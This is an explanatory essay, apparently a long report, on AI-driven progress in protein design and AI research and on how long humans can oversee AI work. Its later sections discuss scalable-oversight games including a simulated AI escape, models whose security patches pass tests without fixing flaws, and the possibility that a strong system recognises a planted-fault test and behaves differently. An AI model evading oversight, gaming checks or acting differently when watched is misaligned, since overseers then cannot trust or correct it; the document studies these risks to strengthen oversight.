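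A protein can bind its target well and still fail as a drug because of problems that a hit rate doesn't measure. Huxiu gives the example of abicipar, an engineered protein for eye disease, which failed because 15.4% of patients developed inflammation. A modified insulin called AspB10 also acted on a second receptor and promoted cancer.

AI-designed treatments have begun to reach patients. On 1 October 2026, a patient with ovarian cancer in Buffalo, New York, became the first to receive GB-5267, a CAR-T therapy that Generate Biomedicines designed with AI. Its designers chose it for how well the cells kill, multiply and persist, rather than for how strongly they bind (Nexithon Technologies' *Generate's GB-5267* (2026)). The trial will test the treatment's safety in 18 people, and larger trials would have to show whether it works.

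### Whether better prediction could replace trials

Better prediction could reduce the number of trials even if each one took as long as before. This has already happened in binder design, where early projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs and recent ones need tens or hundreds. Claude's ranking of its designs would have cut the number further, since 49% of its first choices bound, compared with 27% of all its designs. Testing only the top five designs in each ranking would still have found binders for 13 of the 14 targets on which it succeeded.

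The same improvement in medicine would be a large gain. For example, if one in ten drug candidates entering human trials succeeds, raising that to one in five through better predictions of safety and effectiveness would halve the number of candidates that have to go through trials for each new drug.

But researchers have far less data to learn from at the later stages, when proteins are tested in people. Manifold Bio tested a million designs against 127 targets in a single experiment and found specific binders for 68% of the targets (Manifold Bio). Researchers can't run human trials on that scale, and each trial takes years. An AI might learn a good deal from past trials and from tests in cells and animals, but those are imperfect guides to what a new protein will do in a person.

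Even for binding, the computer scores that Claude used as a guide barely predicted its failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, its designs for the three least successful targets had typical scores of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for two targets where it did well. Among the designs that bound, higher scores were only weakly related to stronger binding.

Laboratory results can fill such gaps. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed short pieces of DNA to bind the blood-clotting protein thrombin, and saw the results of each round before designing the next. Their hit rate rose from 0% to 26% to 42%. For a second protein, it fell from 10% to 4% before rising to 34%. DNA is easier to make than protein, so the cycle may be slower for proteins. Claude had no laboratory feedback in Anthropic's test, so its hit rates there probably understate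 what it could do over several rounds.

The length of each round of testing therefore limits progress. An AI that learns from binding tests can run many rounds in a year, but one that learns from five-year patient outcomes has to wait for them, however good its designs are.

### A fair contest with expert designers

A test of how far AI exceeds expert designers would need to give both sides the same targets, tools, computing budget and number of designs. The targets should have no published binders that either side could copy. The human side should be teams that have won earlier contests, and a laboratory should test all the designs together without knowing who made them. A third group could look for binders by laboratory screening, which would show whether design from scratch is the best method.

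The number of targets matters more than the number of designs for each one, because hit rates vary widely between targets. To show a significant lead, an AI would have to win on all six targets in a contest with six, or on 15 in a contest with 20. The contest should also repeat some attempts, because one run can be misleading. Mythos Preview did better overall than Opus 4.8, but none of its 60 designs for TNFα bound, and all of Claude's binders for that target came from Opus 4.8.

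Each side could submit 30 designs for each of 20 targets, 1,200 in total, which is slightly fewer than the laboratories tested for Claude alone. Judges could then put the best binders from each side into living cells and measure whether they have the intended effect. The cell tests would take longer, but they would test something closer to what a drug has to do.

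## Where gains level off and where they build on each other

People say that gains compound when laboratory results from one round of protein designs improve the next round, when a score keeps rising as a system gets more computing power, and when a small advantage grows through repeated use. These are different processes. For example, a chess engine plays better when it has more time to calculate each move, but winning a match doesn't make it play better in the next one.

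### More computation

Ken Thompson's chess program Belle at first gained about 200 rating points for each extra move it looked ahead, but gained less at greater depths. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, and an efficient search examines roughly the square root of that number, or about six, for each extra move. Looking one move further therefore took about six times as much computation, so Belle's early gains were about 80 points per doubling of computation.

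Suppose an engine did gain 80 points with every doubling and played against its original self. The Elo formula gives these results:

| Doublings of computation | Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 160 | 72% |
| 4 | 320 | 86% |
| 6 | 480 | 94% |
| 8 | 640 | 98% |
| 10 | 800 | 99% |

The rating rises by the same amount with each doubling, but the first two doublings add more than 20 percentage points to the score and the last two add less than 2. Any score with a maximum has to flatten eventually, even if the skill it measures keeps growing. In chess, draws should make the rating flatten too.

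Better software has raised chess ratings more steadily. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes a tester's results for every development version of the chess program Stockfish. Each version played 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine. Stockfish gained about 675 rating points between 2013 and 2026, or about 50 a year, with no sign of speeding up.

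Even when each doubling brings the same gain, as with model size in persuasion, ten doublings take about 1,000 times as much computation, and the next ten take 1,000 times as much again.

### Repeating a small advantage

A small advantage can also grow large without any improvement in skill. Suppose a prediction market prices an event at 50%, and a forecaster knows that the chance is really 54%. That four-point difference is the smallest of Alexander's estimates of what a forecaster at the limit could add. A winning bet earns as much as the forecaster staked. If the forecaster stakes 8% of current funds each time, the average growth rate is

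0.54 × ln(1.08) + 0.46 × ln(0.92) = 0.0032

or about 0.32% a bet. After 1,000 bets, the typical forecaster has about 25 times the starting sum.

With this advantage, money grows fastest at a stake of 8%. At 16%, the typical forecaster would end up roughly where they started, because recovering from a 16% loss takes a 19% gain. Even at 8%, bad luck would leave about one forecaster in ten with less money after 1,000 bets than at the start.

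The startup founder told Alexander about turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, which would have multiplied the money about 57,000-fold. Alexander believes the claim. At a gain of 0.32% a bet, it would take about 3,400 bets in a row, or 16 a day for seven months. Alexander asked whether the founder could do it again, which would turn the $2 million into more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar AIs were competing for what was left.

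Large bets also move the price. Alexander thinks a human trader can usually stake only a few thousand dollars before the market corrects itself. If the limit is $5,000 a bet, a forecaster who stakes 8% of their funds each time reaches it at $62,500. From then on, the funds grow by an average of $400 a bet rather than by a fixed percentage.

### AI that helps to improve AI

The betting advantage stays at four points however rich the forecaster becomes. But in AI research, better AI could help researchers build even better AI. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much faster each advance makes the research and how much harder the next one is.

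Suppose each doubling of some ability makes research twice as fast, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second will take 9 months and the third less than 7. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the second will take 18 months and the third 27. AI helps with the research in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first.

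*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of this research: choosing experiments and interpreting the results. It has eight open-ended tasks similar to work at AI companies. In one task, the researcher picks about a tenth of a large pool of web text to train a small language model. An AI model or a human expert describes each experiment in words, and the same coding agent runs it for both. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

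The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt. Their main measure is

efficiency = expert's computing time / model's computing time to reach the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

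The models' final scores have improved more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change in the trend. The two findings are compatible because attempts usually improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a slightly better method can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. A large reduction in computation may therefore come with only a modest improvement in the final score.

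The tasks were also easier to check than most research at AI companies, and they did not include choosing which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to confirm the drop. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, so AI might do even better with an equal budget.

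None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. The AI result fits the view that AI is better at combining known methods than at inventing new ones, but the test doesn't show that people are better at inventing them. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent a new method.

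Jaffe and Sherburn estimated a limit on performance, which is rarely done outside games. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and repeated 24 experiments nine times each to see how much the scores varied by chance. On their scale, even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211, while always predicting the previous score would give an error of 0.608. The best models have closed about half of this gap. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030, and after that even a much better model could score only slightly better on this test.

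### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it falls whenever the loss does. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, based on samples of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the models' training.

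*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. For a model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 50%, a year at the old rate would raise that probability to 51%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 58%.

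The factor of seven is uncertain. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI used only a small sample of text, and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

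The acceleration may also be a one-time recovery. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the best guide to the underlying pace is the average since 2022, which is roughly 0.045 a year, less than a third of the 2026 rate.

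Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models' abilities but hardly changed their loss, according to Techkoll. At OpenAI, loss fell faster in 2026, but capabilities may not have sped up to match, since neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a change in trend.

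A separate METR review found a smaller acceleration at Anthropic. The company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR guessed that AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't check this guess.

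The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index also became about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then continued at a roughly constant pace. Anthropic may have switched to reasoning models a year later. On this view, each company sped up once, and neither has shown the repeated acceleration that would come from AI improving itself.

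### Code written and software released

Faster work on one step speeds up the whole process only until another step becomes the bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match the extra activity.

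A calculation shows how the first two figures could fit together. Suppose writing code used to take 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77%, so a team can make 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 64% of the work would remain, and releases could rise by only 56%. To go beyond that, AI would have to speed up design, testing and review as well.

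Another possible explanation is that developers wrote code for projects they never finished, or put more into each release. But the large gap between the two figures is a good reason not to treat the amount of code AI writes at a company as a measure of the company's progress. Laboratory trials limit the pace of protein design in a similar way.

METR's review of discoveries found similar unevenness between fields. By August 2026, people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than the year before, and solving mathematical problems somewhat faster. But seven measures of progress in algorithmic efficiency showed no clear acceleration. One was the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. AI had contributed five improvements there, which made up a fairly small share of the overall progress.

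Such a measure is especially relevant to self-improvement, because training that takes less compute lets researchers build better models with the same chips. But METR's figures came before the autumn's mathematical results, and AI companies may keep their most valuable improvements secret.

Jaffe and Sherburn show how much any remaining human work could matter by putting their efficiency trend into an existing economic model of AI research. If AI ran all the research and none of the budget went to people, progress would sustain itself under most of the estimates they considered. If people still received a third of the budget, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of the estimates, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. These results assume that AI's gains on small tasks carry over to the largest training projects, which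 nobody has shown.

### Telling lasting acceleration from a temporary one

OpenAI's next few models should help show whether the fall in loss was a recovery. If the recovery is over, the loss should fall by 0.02 to 0.05 in 2027. If the 2026 pace continues, it should fall by about 0.16. If AI is speeding up its own development, it should fall by more. A slower fall would be harder to interpret, because text has some irreducible error and the loss may be approaching it. Researchers could check this by testing the same models on several kinds of text, since the loss is unlikely to reach its limit on all of them at once.

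Total progress also depends on how many chips a company has, so its research could look faster just because it bought more of them. A better measure is how much computation the company needs each quarter to reach the same loss. This controls for hardware, as the Stockfish tests did by using a fixed machine.

Even this measure can mislead, because some methods help more as training runs get larger (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times as much computation 4 times as efficient. A company could therefore seem to be discovering better methods when much of the gain came from using larger runs. Davidson thinks companies already measure progress often enough to keep this effect small, and wants them to publish the data.

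Companies could directly test how much AI contributes to the acceleration by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams using either the newest model or one from a year earlier. They would compare how much each project improved the next AI model, rather than how much code or how many experiments it produced. If the newest model's advantage grew from one year's trial to the next, that would be much stronger evidence of lasting acceleration than a single jump.

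Tests of AI abilities should also include tasks that developers have not trained for. Progress sped up on three of the four capability measures Epoch AI examined, around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If AI is becoming better at research in general, progress should eventually speed up on tests like this one too.

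## How long people can oversee AI work

People can oversee a system that is far better than they are, as long as its work is much easier to check than to produce. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 attempts if someone tries the prime numbers in order, but checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. With longer numbers, the search soon becomes enormous, while the check stays quick.

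An AI system's work is harder to check when the system claims that something doesn't exist. If it finds a security flaw in a program, it can supply an input that makes the program crash, and anyone can try it. If it reports that the program has no flaws left, no single test can confirm this, and a reviewer might have to repeat the whole search. Overseers often need to confirm claims like this because they want to know that the work contains nothing harmful, as well as that it does its job.

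### What people can still check

Mathematics is the easiest field to oversee. With a proof checker, people only have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, and they can rely on the result without knowing why it is true. A wider gap between AI and mathematicians hardly weakens this check, at least while the statements use concepts that people already understand. If AI systems start proving theorems about concepts they invented, people could find that the hard part is understanding what has been proved.

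People can't check a forecast until after the event, which is often too late. A government that has to decide this month whether to evacuate an embassy can't wait to see whether the AI's forecast of war was right. Even afterwards, one outcome is weak evidence, since events that a good forecaster calls 70% likely fail to happen three times in ten. The government can instead look at the AI's record on earlier questions. Building that record takes months for questions about the next few weeks, but decades for questions about the next ten years.

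A laboratory can measure how well a new protein binds without anyone understanding its design. People could therefore oversee an AI that designs proteins much better than they do, but only as fast as they can run the tests, and side effects in patients may take years to appear.

Arguments are harder to check, because readers have to rely on the same judgement that the argument is meant to change. In the persuasion experiments, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. A listener could look up each claim, but the AI made about 37 in each conversation, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than three hours. Much professional advice, such as whether to buy a company or approve a safety plan, comes as an argument of this kind. Comparing this advice with what experts would have said doesn't help once the AI is better than the experts, as Manheim argues.

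Computer code is somewhere in between. Automatic tests can show that a program gives the right answers in the cases someone thought to test, but a person usually has to read the code to judge the rest. Programming also has the best evidence on how human review changes when AI greatly increases the amount of work to check.

### Code review when output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

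| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew, about nine times as many changes went through without human review.

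The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, so reviewers don't seem to have become lazier. People apparently had a fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra pull requests went to AI tools or were approved without comment. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show how many.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the company's code. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

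It is much weaker evidence that review was still good. Developers undo a change only if someone notices a problem, so a fault that stays hidden for a year doesn't affect the figure. The company may also have labelled mostly safer changes as AI-written. If quality didn't fall, the AI reviewers may have caught as many faults as people used to, or human review may never have caught many. These explanations have very different implications for harder work, and the study doesn't show which is right. It also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

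Human review now often depends on AI. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Most also checked whether the AI's comments were valid, and far fewer let AI write review comments without supervision. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

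*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. By Anthropic's account, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

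Volume and difficulty call for different remedies. A company with too much code to review can hire more reviewers, slow down, or check a random sample. None of these helps if the reviewers can't understand the code, however long they look at it.

### A backlog of software flaws

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses AI models to search important software for security flaws. The company pays outside security firms to check the findings before it reports them to the people who maintain the software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and these were the totals on 2 November.

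| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms judged valid | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers had received | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". At the average pace of the past year, the firms would need up to five years to review the remaining 31,590 findings, even if the models found nothing more. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the totals at over 29,000 findings and about 6,000 reviews. Less than a month later, the totals had risen by roughly 9,000 findings but only a few hundred reviews.

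Critics often cite a lower number of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed and lists 4,866 more that maintainers have received. These figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which also counted only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, the figure of 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while 217 counts only those the ledger lists as "fixed". Even by the higher count, maintainers have fixed only about one reported flaw in eight.

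The backlog shows that AI can find possible flaws much faster than people can deal with them. It isn't evidence that people review them badly, because maintainers had received many of the reports only in the previous two months and may reasonably leave a flaw alone if attackers can't reach it.

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about 17% of the total, according to KIberblick. The firms gave priority to the most serious findings, so the rest may be less reliable. The confirmed findings also include previously reported flaws and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix.

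Maintainers can be harder to convince that a reported flaw is real or serious. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received a batch of Anthropic's reports that apparently had no outside review. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, went through 34 of them. According to VulnCheck, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still awaiting a decision. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and is critical of Anthropic's project, but these comparisons suggest that human reviewers were still correcting real mistakes.

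Maintainers who sign up for Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* now get the models' reports sooner, before anyone has reviewed them. This removes the delay at Anthropic, but maintainers then have to check the reports themselves, and many already have more than they can handle.

People could check AI work faster if the AI supplied better evidence. KIberblick uses AI in its own small search for flaws. It cross-checks each finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. A project this small may have chosen easier cases, but a demonstration lets a maintainer directly test a claim that would otherwise take hours to assess.

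### Weaker judges of stronger systems

Adding more reviewers won't help if they can't recognise a fault. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors *scalable oversight*. They often study it by having a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one, because the gap in ability is much easier to vary between two models than between a model and a person.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. In one, a judge reads a debate and decides which side is right. In another, the overseer inspects programs for hidden faults. The other two are Mafia, a party game about finding a secret opponent, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company. The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The difference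 between the overseer's rating and its opponent's gives the overseer's chance of success.

They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They assumed that a model needs a minimum general ability to play a game at all, then improves steadily with general ability until it plays about as well as the game allows. The rate of improvement varied by game and by role, so a model rated 400 points higher on Chatbot Arena may be much more or much less than 400 points stronger in a particular game.

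Against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, overseers succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in the debates, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code inspections and 9.4% in the escape game. Their success rate generally fell further as the gap grew. The debate result is no better than the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

These figures already allow for help from intermediate overseers. In this method, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and that overseeing is easier than evading oversight, so an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal general strength. Dividing the 800 points into equal steps gives these results:

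| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but eight create too many chances to fail. Even the best chain fails two times in three. If overseeing is no easier than evading oversight, extra steps lower the chance of success. For example, with a 400-point gap, a single step would succeed 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps would both succeed only 6% of the time.

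The trend in debate is more encouraging than its 51.7% result. Judges became more accurate as their general ability increased, but stronger debaters were no better at persuading them. In the code inspections, by contrast, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start, and increasingly so as both sides improve. Earlier experiments they cite also found that interacting with a stronger model can make judges more accurate.

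The percentages are rough guides at best. The models date from early 2025 or before, the games are much simpler than real oversight, and the researchers got the figures by extending fitted lines. No people took part as overseers, and a human overseer has advantages that the games leave out, such as taking a week to investigate or refusing to use the work. It is also unclear how much AI companies use these methods. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

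### Learning from a stronger player

People could also keep up for longer by learning from the systems they oversee. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four top chess grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero that human players had not discovered.

AlphaZero's neural network represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. To find the ideas, the researchers first looked for simple patterns in those numbers that would explain why AlphaZero preferred one plan to another. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and another AI program could learn to use it. They then collected chess positions that illustrated each remaining idea.

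The grandmasters looked for the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried other positions. All four improved. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting was. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side, which was the only plan that kept its advantage. The researchers think AlphaZero is more flexible than people because it didn't learn human habits about which ideas belong in which positions.

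The result shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows, even when nobody knew beforehand what the system had learned. But the researchers chose ideas that another program could learn, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's skill is teachable. The study also had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice. Teaching is also easier in chess, because anyone can check an idea by playing on from the position.

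People may be able to oversee a system without learning enough to match it. A grandmaster who understands why AlphaZero moved its queen back can recognise a good plan of that kind without being able to find the next one. Professional Go players have improved since they began studying with strong programs, but the programs still play much better than they do.

People don't necessarily learn anything from ordinary use of AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they weren't much faster on average. Companies that want their staff to remain good overseers may therefore have to set aside time for learning, as the chess study did.

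### An estimate of the time left

If AI's lead over its overseers grows at a steady rate, the time left before oversight fails is

time left = (gap at which oversight fails − present gap) / yearly growth of the gap

The present gap is AI's lead over its overseers at producing the work. The gap at which oversight fails depends on how much easier the work is to check than to produce, and on how reliable the overseers need to be. If checking is easier by *a* rating points, and overseers have to succeed with probability *p*, the Elo formula gives

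gap at which oversight fails = a − 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Suppose that checking is 800 points easier than producing, and that overseers need to catch 90% of serious faults. Oversight then fails when AI's lead reaches 800 − 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 418 points. If AI now leads by 100 points and gains another 100 each year, that will happen in (418 − 100)/100, or about 3.2 years. All these inputs are invented, and changing any one of them can change the result a lot.

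| Change to the example | Time left |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 years |
| The gap grows by 50 points a year | 6.4 years |
| The gap grows by 200 points a year | 1.6 years |
| AI is already 200 points ahead | 2.2 years |
| Checking is 1,000 points easier than producing | 5.2 years |
| Checking is 600 points easier than producing | 1.2 years |
| Overseers need to catch 95% of faults | 1.9 years |
| Overseers need to catch 99% of faults | None; the limit passed a year ago |

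Small errors in several estimates can add up. If checking is 600 to 1,000 points easier than doing the work, the present gap is 0 to 200 points, and the gap grows by 50 to 200 points a year, the time left could be anything from about a month to more than 12 years. That range assumes the overseers' required reliability doesn't change. The last row of the table also shows that oversight can be good enough for one purpose and already inadequate for another. For example, catching 90% of faults might be fine for a shopping website but not for pacemaker software.

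Nobody has measured these quantities for human overseers. Researchers would have to estimate how often people catch faults in the work of AI systems at several levels of ability, and repeat the tests as the systems improve. The chess ratings can't replace these tests because they measure how well engines play, rather than how well people can check their moves.

The gap may also grow unevenly. In the example, AI has to gain another 318 points before oversight fails. If its yearly gain starts at 100 points and doubles every year, this takes about 1.7 years instead of the 3.2 years it takes at a steady rate. If its yearly gain halves every year, the total gain never exceeds about 144 points, and oversight never fails. Whether progress is speeding up or approaching a ceiling can therefore matter more than the current gap.

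The date when people can no longer check AI work would differ by field, even if everyone agreed on how to estimate it. People may never lose the ability to check whether formal proofs are correct. In forecasting, the gap between AI and the best human experts is close to zero and may stay small if chance limits both, but nobody can check a long-range forecast in time. Some listeners may already be unable to judge an AI's persuasive arguments on their merits. An AI company's work includes code, experiments, forecasts and arguments, so its overseers could lose the ability to check some parts years before others.

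The formula also leaves out the amount of work to be reviewed. Suppose the software company's pull requests double in number every year while its reviewers keep commenting on the same number of them. The share with written comments would fall from 21% to about 5% in two years, even if the code got no harder to understand.

Nor does oversight have to fail on a particular date. Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a repeated risk. If each test of oversight has a probability *q* of failing permanently, and tests happen at intervals of length *τ*, the time until there is a 50% chance that control has been lost is

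half-life = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − q)

A 1% risk once a year gives a half-life of 69 years, while the same risk once a month gives one of less than six years. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, each test is independent, and nobody can recover from a failure. The last assumption fits an AI that permanently escapes human control much better than a bug that someone can fix the next day. The calculation also suggests that an organisation could lengthen the half-life by facing dangerous situations less often, even if its overseers got no better at handling them.

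### Handing the checking to AI

When there is too much AI work for people to check, or it is too difficult, the obvious response is to let AI check it. An AI reviewer can read every line another AI writes, at the same speed and with the same knowledge. At the software company, AI was already reviewing 84% of pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who wrote that there was "really no choice" but to ask another copy of Astra to read the first one's output.

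People often delegate checks without understanding every detail. Doctors rely on laboratory tests they couldn't carry out themselves, and mathematicians rely on proof checkers. They have good reasons to trust these checks. For example, experts can inspect the small core of a proof checker. On this view, people don't need to understand everything an AI produces if they can establish that the AI checking it is reliable.

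The objection to having a second AI check the first one's work is that people then have to trust the checker instead. A language model is much too large and complicated to inspect the way people can inspect a proof checker. If people could tell whether its judgements about very difficult work were correct, they might not need it to check the work. Bodkin and colleagues call approving AI-written work without understanding it "meaningless".

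Two AI systems may also make the same mistakes. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults will get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 10% will still get through. Models from the same company seem likely to be closer to the second case because they have much the same training. Using models from different developers should help, but those models also share much of their training text.

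Automatic tests have a similar weakness. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of mid-2026 try to repair six serious, complicated security flaws. The models rarely repaired one completely without changing how the program worked. Some repairs passed the tests without removing the underlying cause, and an overseer who saw only the test results would have thought that these had worked. The researchers chose hard cases, and newer models may do better.

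Despite this objection, people can learn something about a checker they can't match by planting faults in a piece of work and counting how many it finds. Because the testers already know where the faults are, they don't need to be better reviewers than the checker. If it finds all of 300 planted faults, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults like those. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test AI companies' oversight systems in roughly this way, by directing an AI to subvert the research and seeing whether the company notices.

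Testing a checker with planted faults can give much stronger evidence that the checker is unreliable than that it is safe to rely on. Faults that people invent may be easier to find than the ones a much stronger system would make, and that system might recognise the test and behave differently.

Bodkin and colleagues propose keeping people responsible for understanding the work even when AI does most of it. Independent auditors would pick important pieces of a company's AI research, and the staff in charge would have to explain them without help from AI. The staff would need to thoroughly understand the design and how it behaves, but they wouldn't have to explain why a neural network works when nobody in the industry can. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they understood it, and repeated failures would suspend the whole team's right to release anything.

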